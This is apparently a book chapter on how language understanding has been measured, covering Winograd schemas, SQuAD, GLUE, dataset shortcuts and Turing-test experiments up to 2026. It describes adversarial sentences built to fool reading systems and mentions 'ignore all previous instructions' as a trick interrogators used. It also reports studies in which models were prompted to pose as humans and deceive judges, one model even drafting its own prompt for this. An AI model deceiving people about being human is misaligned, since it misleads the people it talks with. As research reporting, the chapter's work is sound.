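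The effect on jobs is real but hard to measure. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36 percent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, economists at Oxford, compared American regions where people used Google Translate more and less. They estimated in 2025 that without machine translation the United States would have added about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. The loss was mostly slower growth. Census figures show the combined employment of translators and interpreters still rising from 2020 to 2023, although machines could not do interpreters' work well at the time.

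Translation of specialized and high-stakes texts has been slower to change. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models in a competition on English-to-Turkish scientific texts still fell well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology. American health regulations issued in 2024 require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical documents, such as those that affect a patient's rights. Commercial fiction has less protection, and in late 2024 the largest Dutch publisher said it would try translating some novels into English by machine, with the authors' consent and one round of human editing.

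## Tests of language understanding, from Winograd schemas to SuperGLUE

To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to know what "it" refers to. The French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so the pronoun is *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase. English grammar allows either reading, but people choose the trophy because they know how containers work, usually without noticing the ambiguity. If "small" replaces "big," they choose the suitcase.

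A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who built SHRDLU and used a similar pair, about city councilmen and demonstrators, in his 1972 thesis. Around 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed using a collection of these pairs to test whether machines understand language.

### Why statistics were supposed to fail

Levesque wanted a test that a program could not pass by giving evasive answers, as it can in conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explained why they also expected statistics to be no help. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any rule that ignores the word that changes will average 50 percent. For example, a program that always chooses the first noun will be right for "big" and wrong for "small." They expected that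 paying attention to the changed word would not help much, because pairs like "given" and "received" occur in very similar contexts. They called the test "Google-proof" and thought that a program could beat guessing only by working out what was going on in the sentence.

Winograd schemas test understanding only if they are carefully written. If a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can work out who "they" are just by counting how often "pregnant" occurs near "women." A sentence about a race car zooming past a school bus has the same problem, because race cars are associated with speed. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, could produce about three good schemas an hour. The set that most researchers use has only 273 sentences.

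Some people doubted from the beginning that the test would work. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Eduard Hovy, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on uses for crummy translation, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test.

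### From chance to 90 percent in three years

The only contest took place in July 2016, with a $25,000 prize from the speech company Nuance. To win, a system had to score at least 90 percent in two rounds and come within 5 points of human accuracy. The first round had 60 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, mostly from books, and only systems that did well on these would go on to the schemas. The organizers had tested a larger pool of material on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time, according to *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016).

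Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems, with official scores from 32 to 48 percent. After the organizers corrected some punctuation that had confused one team's programs, the best score was 58 percent, and no system reached the second round. Most of the other systems relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

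Scores on the 273 schemas then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules plus web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model from Google | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa with extra training | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

People had scored 92 percent on about half of this set in one study and 86.5 percent on the whole set in another, so the last two systems performed at about the human level. Vid Kocijan produced the BERT result as a graduate student, which fit Hovy's prediction.

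In 2018, Google's program wrote out the sentence twice, once with "the trophy" in place of "it" and once with "the suitcase," and a language model calculated which version was more probable. An n-gram model chooses "actress" over "across" by the same comparison, but a neural network can take the whole sentence into account. The big gain in late 2019 came from fine-tuning, which means taking a network that has already learned from a large amount of text and training it further on examples of the task. The researchers needed far more than 273 sentences for this.

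### WinoGrande

For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid people online to write about 38,000 pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd's. To keep the writers from repeating themselves, the researchers gave each one a random how-to article and asked for a pair that used a word from it. Other workers checked the questions, and about two thirds passed.

The researchers then looked for giveaways that people would miss. They had a neural network turn each problem into a list of numbers and trained 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answer from the numbers, each on a different random part of the data. If more than three quarters of the classifiers that hadn't trained on a problem got it right, the researchers removed it as probably too easy. They repeated this until few such problems were left. In one pair they removed, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks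 because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program can solve the pair by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved.

People answered 94 percent of the remaining problems correctly, and the best system 79.1 percent. By 2021 a system trained on several sets of common-sense questions had reached 91 percent. GPT-4, given only a few examples, scored 87.5 percent in 2023, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). WinoGrande therefore lasted only slightly longer than the original schemas had after neural language models arrived. Kocijan and colleagues also found careless items in WinoGrande. In one, a waiter tries to cover round tables with "square tablecloths," and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

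### The verdict of the people who made the test

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three who had presented the test in 2012, co-wrote the 2022 paper that declared it defeated. They called the defeat "sobering." The test was easy for people and easy to score, as they had hoped, but they now thought that passing it was little evidence of common sense. They wrote that they had been wrong to assume a machine would have to solve the problem the way people do.

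Researchers had several reasons to distrust the high scores. Some had found that simple word associations reveal the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, a roof is more likely than a tree to need repairing. But these sentences can't explain much of RoBERTa's score. It got about 246 sentences right, and even if that included all 37, it got 209 of the other 236, or 89 percent. Memorization is a more plausible worry, since the schemas had been on the web for years. OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, but leaving out the suspect sentences lowered GPT-3's score by less than three points.

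The better argument is that a good score doesn't show that a system can use the same knowledge elsewhere. It can know that large things don't fit into small containers when it resolves a pronoun and still fail to use that fact when packing a box or following a story. Kocijan and colleagues noted that language models of the time often produced nonsense, and cited experiments in which models chose the right answer but could not pick out the right explanation for it. They were surely right that a system's answers on 273 short sentences can't prove it has common sense. But they also thought the same models would likely solve schemas about subjects the collection had missed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models had only learned a trick.

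Levesque and his colleagues were right that word order and simple counts would fail, as the scores up to 2018 show. They did not foresee that a statistical method could learn enough from text to appear to use background knowledge. They designed the test to distinguish statistics from knowledge, which it can't do if a system acquires its knowledge through statistics.

### SQuAD

Most researchers spent these years on larger tests. *SQuAD*, released in June 2016, has 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Online workers wrote the questions. The system gets a paragraph with each question, and the answer is always a run of words in that paragraph. For example, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" comes with a paragraph on the weather in which precipitation "falls under gravity," and the answer is "gravity." Watson, by contrast, had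 to find the right text before it could answer.

There are two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a worker gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the worker's answer, and R is the share of the worker's words that are in the system's, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a worker marked "movement of the monsoon trough" as the correct answer and the system answers "monsoon trough." The scoring ignores "the," so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero.

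For the human baseline, the researchers had at least two more workers answer each test question, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes, and scored the second worker's answer against the others. People got 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1. Most of the mismatches were like the monsoon example, in which two workers agreed about the answer but marked different amounts of text. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) records a higher baseline for the revised version, SQuAD 1.1, of 82.3 percent exact match and 91.2 percent F1. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and found a human F1 of 80.7, so the choice of method could change the human baseline by about ten points.

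Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score in January 2018, and some newspapers reported that machines could now read better than people. Systems did not pass the human F1 score until September of that year, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). These systems had trained on tens of thousands of the workers' answers, so they could learn how much of a phrase a worker usually marks. The people they were compared with had no such practice, so beating them on exact match by a point or two is poor evidence of better reading.

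In 2018 the Stanford group released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. A system had to recognize these and decline to answer. This time the human baseline was a majority vote among about five workers, which is fairer to people. Systems surpassed that baseline in March 2019, ten months after the first scores.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A system could be very good at SQuAD and useless for anything else. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine tasks into one score, to favor systems whose knowledge of English carried over from task to task. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. When GLUE launched in April 2018, the best average score was 70.0.

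BERT came out that October and scored about 80. Google had trained it to fill in missing words in a large amount of text, then fine-tuned a copy for each task. The following May, Nangia and Bowman (2019) published the first human scores for most of the tasks in *Human vs. Muppet*, a title that refers to the *Sesame Street* names of BERT and several of its rivals. They gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, had five workers label each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority answer. People averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system at the time, but by early July a system had reached 88.4.

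People did worse than BERT at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Nangia and Bowman admit that they could not write short instructions that matched the official labels, whereas BERT had learned them from 364,000 examples. When they counted only items on which all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT across all nine tasks grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. The machines had therefore learned some of the habits of whoever labeled the data.

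The same group had already prepared a replacement. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers for difficult tasks and selected eight from about 30 proposals. The eight include yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, a choice between two possible causes of an event, Winograd schemas, and a test of whether a word like "board" has the same meaning in two phrases. Their best version of BERT averaged 71.5 and people 89.8, a gap they expected to be hard to close. The human scores for four tasks again came from the majority answer of five trained workers, but on only 100 test items, and the other four came from earlier papers.

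Microsoft's DeBERTa closed the gap with people in about 20 months, scoring 89.9 on December 29, 2020, as the paper *DeBERTa* (2020) reports. Several DeBERTa models combined scored 90.3 a week later. The single model's 0.1 lead over people is meaningless because half of the human figures come from such small samples. The official average also leaves out two diagnostic sets, on which people did better. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides DeBERTa's results by the human ones. On average, DeBERTa scores about 1 percent above people on the eight tasks, but about 1 percent below them when the diagnostic sets are included.

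In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found other problems with the comparison. One group of workers had earned only $3.60 an hour, and some of the official answers were wrong. For example, one passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer marks it as "true" that washing your hair with shower gel is bad, so a person who reads the passage correctly loses a point.

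This table gives the dates. The saturation dates in the last column are approximate because scores level off gradually.

| | Released | Human score | Systems passed it | Time taken | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 91.2 | September 2018 | 27 months | 4 years |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Mid-2018 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 10 months | 2 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | By July 2019 | 15 months | 15 months |
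| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | December 2020 | 20 months | 3 years |

### Right answers from shortcuts

As these scores rose, other researchers checked whether the systems were relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern in the test data that lets a system answer correctly without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the method. A program changes some of the words in the question, invents a false answer of the right type, such as Chicago when the correct answer is Prague, and combines them into a statement. People then correct the grammar. The new sentence resembles the question but is about something else, so it should not change the answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading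 Comprehension Systems* (2017), the average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent, while the human score fell only from about 93 to 80. The systems had evidently been looking for the sentence that shared the most words with the question, which is usually the right one in an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph.

A simpler experiment exposed a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The largest collection of examples at the time was Stanford's SNLI. To create it, online workers read photo captions, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false.

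Workers who write hundreds of these sentences develop habits. An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, as in "There are at least three people on a loading dock." To write one that might be true, a worker can add a motive, as in the claim that the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family." The quickest way to write a false one is to deny something, as in the claim that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks."

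A program can learn these habits by counting. Suppose "not" occurs in 10 of every 1,000 true sentences, 20 of every 1,000 possible ones and 120 of every 1,000 false ones. If the program answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, it will be right 120 times out of 150, or 80 percent of the time, without using the caption. Many other words are weaker clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "nobody," "no" and "never" as further signs of contradiction, and "person," "something" and "outside" as signs of a sentence that might be true.

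The counts above are invented, but real datasets show the same effect. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a simple classifier that never saw the premise labeled 67 percent of SNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34 percent, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020). On MNLI, a more varied collection that is also part of GLUE, the classifier scored about 53 percent. Good systems that read both sentences scored close to 90 percent on SNLI, so they must have made some use of the premise, but less than their scores suggested.

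In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a shortcut that uses both sentences. They suspected that systems accepted a hypothesis whenever all its words were in the premise. This usually works, but "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does not imply "The lawyer advised the actor." Their test set, HANS, has many items like this, as well as items in which the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise or a complete clause within it and still does not follow. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. BERT, trained on MNLI, did far worse than chance on most of the misleading items.

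### How later models did on the same tests

Bigger models mostly stopped making errors on reordered words, without anyone building in a rule about the passive voice. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a version of DeBERTa trained on MNLI scored 98.5 percent on the HANS items with overlapping words, and that a version of Google's T5 trained on SNLI scored 99 percent. Models that learned from prompts instead of fine-tuning were less consistent. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that an early GPT-4 got over 90 percent of the misleading items right when the words were only rearranged, but fewer than half when the hypothesis was a piece or a clause of the premise.

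Progress on the misleading SQuAD sentences was less clear. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that the best BERT-based system also did best on these sentences, but mainly because it was better at SQuAD in general. Training on misleading sentences can also create a new shortcut, since a system can learn to ignore the last sentence if the added one always comes last.

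The clues in inference data remained when language models wrote the items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had GPT-4 and other models write hypotheses in place of the workers. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labeled 72 percent of SNLI's own test items correctly, and 88 percent of GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have reproduced the patterns in the workers' writing in a stronger form.

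*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes ANLI, a dataset that is harder to solve by relying on superficial patterns. Over three rounds, people wrote hypotheses to fool a current model, with a stronger model each round. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored about 43 percent, barely more than a version given only the hypothesis.

### What still separates systems in 2026

ANLI still does, at least among models that have not trained for it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives these scores for three commercial or openly available models:

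| | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |

(RTE is an older inference test included in both GLUE and SuperGLUE.) The scores differ widely, but they don't give a useful ranking of the models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, is best on two tests and worst on the other. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek could not reason in writing before answering, because the researchers scored them by the probability they gave each possible answer. The differences probably reflect what counts as "following" in each test as much as how well the models understand English.

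The researchers also deleted all the nouns from the test sentences. GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its lead over guessing on MNLI, which left it with about 60 percent of the items correct, but only 26 percent of its lead on ANLI. The remaining words can give legitimate evidence, since a "not" in only one sentence of a pair often does signal a contradiction. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone could properly judge 60 percent of these pairs without knowing what they were about. Researchers still need to check high MNLI scores in this way, eight years after the experiments with SNLI.

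Other single-sentence tests that are still difficult for current models, such as the negation tests of 2026, mostly isolate one weakness. Developers now compare their best models largely on long tasks, such as web research and programming, in which understanding the instructions is only a small part of the difficulty.

### What benchmark lifetimes measure

The lifetimes of the four benchmarks in the table did not keep shrinking, and SuperGLUE outlasted both GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. This weakens the common argument that the benchmarks' short lives prove progress was speeding up, although they were short compared with the quarter of a century that Switchboard lasted.

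How long a test lasts also depends on where its designers set the starting score and the target. The first published model for SQuAD was about 36 points behind people, while GLUE began only 17 points behind the human score that Nangia and Bowman later measured. SuperGLUE's designers deliberately dropped tasks that were too hard for people without long training, along with those that BERT already did well. This left tasks just beyond the reach of current models, which would not last long if the field made any progress.

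The two versions of SQuAD allow a fairer comparison. The AI Index starts its count for each at an F1 of about 67, roughly 23 points below people. Systems took 25 months to close the gap on the original and 10 months on the harder version. This is good evidence that progress was faster in 2018 and 2019, but most of that progress came from one change, the switch to fine-tuning large pretrained networks like BERT. The same change accounts for much of the rise on GLUE and on the Winograd schemas. That one method improved so many different tasks is more impressive than how quickly systems matched people on any single test, because shortcuts in one set of questions would not explain it.

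*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no fixed set of tasks can measure language understanding in general, though researchers had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as if they did. A later example is ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using in early 2023. According to Declerck and colleagues, it scored 58 percent at that time on SuperGLUE's questions about causes and effects. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, and the best specialized systems, which few ChatGPT users had heard of, scored 99 percent.

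## Conversation and the Turing test, from 1950 to 2026

A program can mark answers to SuperGLUE's questions against official ones, but nobody can write an answer key for a conversation. The usual substitute comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed that a person put typed questions to a hidden machine and a hidden human and try to tell them apart.

### Turing's forecast

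Turing began with a parlor game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most people who run the test now use a simpler version, in which the interrogator questions one person and one machine and has to pick the human.

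Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 percent figure is part of this forecast, not the pass mark of the test. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine could fulfill the forecast even if interrogators still identified it more often than not.

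Turing's forecast is also separate from his argument about thinking. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. He granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that it would lose the game, so losing would prove little about whether it could think. He also predicted that the use of words would change enough by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted."

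In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the answer comes back as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but he may well have included it on purpose, because a machine that added instantly and perfectly would be easy to identify.

### The Loebner Prize

Programs could fool people surprisingly early. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's words into a question, swapping "I" and "you." A few years later the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and of real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program. Weizenbaum replied satirically that a typewriter with no computer attached was an equally good model of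 infantile autism, because it did not respond at all.

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theater equipment in New York, established an annual contest, first held in November 1991. He offered $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person, and a smaller prize each year for the most humanlike entry. Shieber, who was a referee in the first round at Boston's Computer Museum, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Because the organizers knew that no program could pass Turing's test, they let each contestant choose a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile." Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each.

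The judges took a program for a person 8 times out of 60. Five of those mistakes were about the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation." It used ELIZA's methods, though not very well. When one judge complained that it was being difficult, it repeated the complaint with the pronouns changed, ending "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" But nonsense can pass for whimsy, so few of its answers could seem wrong. Shieber used the name "PARRY's finesse" for the strategy of picking a character whom people expect to be evasive and to answer with non sequiturs. Three judges decided that a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much.

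Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that it did not suit the technology of the time. Loebner answered that it was a way to measure the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). Shieber was right, because if judges may not probe for weaknesses, the easiest way to win is to hide them. The organizer, Robert Epstein, said after the first round that there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA, a conclusion Shieber doubted. IBM's researchers were developing Candide at the time, and the contest had no way to measure their work.

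Later rounds dropped the restriction on topics, but the winners still depended on a strong character. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, had firm opinions about Bill Clinton, and that the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. A program playing a character with strong opinions or an urgent problem can steer the conversation toward subjects its programmers have prepared. The contest last took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000 prize.

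### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Ten of 30 judges took it for a human after five-minute conversations. Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* that the organizers had set the pass mark at 30 percent. They evidently got this figure by subtracting Turing's 70 percent from 100.

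By the organizers' count, the program barely met the literal terms of Turing's forecast, fourteen years late. The count is weak evidence because, with only 30 judges, a result of 33 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 53 percent. Like PARRY, the program had a persona that excused its failures, since a boy writing in a foreign language might be expected to use bad English, lack knowledge and change the subject. *The Verge*'s report, *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*, quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that the "constant misdirection and deflection" becomes obvious to anyone who understands how such programs work. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who blamed the test because "humans are too easy to trick," and notes earlier reports of other chatbots passing.

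Goostman performed better than Weintraub's program, but it also relied on prepared replies. Neural networks were already translating whole sentences by 2014, but Goostman did not use them.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Ray Kurzweil, whose predicted dates for advances in speech recognition had mostly been too early, was among those who rejected the Reading result. He did so even though he had bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

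The two men wrote much stricter rules, which appear in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, compared with the five minutes Goostman's judges had. The interviews total 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

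Kapor and Kurzweil each gave their reasons in *Bet 1* (2002). Kapor could imagine a machine winning *Jeopardy!*, which only required retained facts. But he thought most human knowledge comes from having a body, feelings and surroundings, and that people never write most of it down. A machine that learned from books would therefore lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about experiences everyone shares.

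Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and brain scanning to improve just as fast. He thought that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. Engineers would then copy the brain's methods, and once the machine had basic language skills, it would read all of human literature. He thought no simpler method could pass a properly designed test. So far he has been wrong about the method, because the programs that now do best at the test were built without brain scans, mostly by training them to predict text on an enormous scale. He had expected large-scale reading to be the last stage.

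*How hard should the Turing test be?* (July 2014) reported that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The bet was still open at the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have held a session under its rules, and neither man appears to have conceded. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 525 people who answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

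### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the first three-party test in which people could not pick out the machine. They released the results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In May 2026 they published them, with an additional experiment, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

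The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator questioned a person and a machine for up to five minutes, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and then had to choose which one was human. The machines' replies came after a delay based on the length of the messages, so that they did not arrive suspiciously fast.

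Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions the human participants had received. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona prompt because it worked best of five in an earlier trial. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and a copy of ELIZA.

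After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The first three columns of figures show the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. The last column shows the share of correct choices, which is the number to compare with Turing's 70 percent.

| | Students | Prolific | Both | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
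| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human far more often than they did the real people. This can happen because interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how people write. The prompt told GPT-4.5 to match that idea, while the human witnesses wrote as themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

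Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as "ignore all previous instructions." Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, which counts against Kapor's argument. People have evidently written down much of what he thought was tacit. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often did no better than the others.

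The experiment has two weaknesses. The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, and the researchers wrote the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

### Longer conversations, another language and speech

To deal with the first weakness, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific, and fixed each game at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5. When the models were given the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of its games and Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. They chose ELIZA in 17 percent. The figures for Llama and ELIZA were about ten points lower than with Prolific's interrogators in the five-minute version. The extra time may have helped people a little,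 but they still could not tell either language model from a person.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, addressed the second weakness. In a Finnish-language test in May 2026, they described the experiment to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details, and it warned against lists and constant friendly approval. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. ChatGPT 5.2 then used this prompt to play against Finns in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Bergen's doubt was fair for the models of early 2025, but this model apparently could identify what passing the test required.

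The Finnish study had so few games that the interrogators' true accuracy could be as high as about two thirds. A typical interrogator also asked only five questions, even though the games were long. However, Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance their prediction that the model would fail, so they probably didn't design the test to favor it.

Judges with special knowledge have done better. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is the best evidence so far for Kapor, and two-hour interviews would allow this kind of questioning. Jones and Bergen used only lay interrogators, and they suggest trying experts in psychology or AI as interrogators.

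Results also depend on the format. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real online group discussions with ones written by a language model, and identified the real one 61 percent of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and human judges were correct about 73 percent of the time. Machines were still easier to detect in speech than in text. This justifies some caution about the speech researchers' statement on ten-minute phone calls, although an unsuspecting caller is easier to fool than a judge listening for a machine.

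### How late Turing was

Turing's "about fifty years" ended around 2000. Goostman is the earliest candidate for success and the least convincing. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted with one partner for two minutes instead of five, with no human for comparison. They were right in only 60 percent of the games against language models, according to *Who are you?*. GPT-4 did well in another one-partner test, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025). But in three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time, as Jones and Bergen note.

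The 2025 experiment therefore best marks when the forecast came true, after 75 years instead of 50. That is good for a prediction made when only a handful of computers existed, and much better than Dostert's forecast of three to five years for translation. With the persona prompt, interrogators were right about both models well under 70 percent of the time. With the basic prompt, the rate was close to that threshold, at 72 to 74 percent among the students and 53 to 58 percent on Prolific.

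Turing predicted almost exactly how much memory computers would have. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a new home computer in 2000. But he was wrong to think this would be enough. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at 16 binary digits per weight. A smaller model might have passed too, but nobody in 2000 had a program that could make use of even the memory Turing had allowed for.

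Turing was less accurate in predicting that, by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Anyone who said in 2000 that machines think would have met plenty of disagreement, and still would in 2026, including from people who accept Searle's argument that running a program can't produce understanding.

### Whether the judges were merely gullible

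Marcus was no more impressed in 2025 than in 2014. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he wrote that ELIZA, Goostman and GPT-4.5 with its slangy persona "all prey on the human tendency to over-attribute intelligence." He added that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. That fits GPT-4o, but it scored only two points lower than ELIZA, a difference too small to mean anything. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt scored 13 points higher than ELIZA, although the difference was not statistically significant in either group separately.

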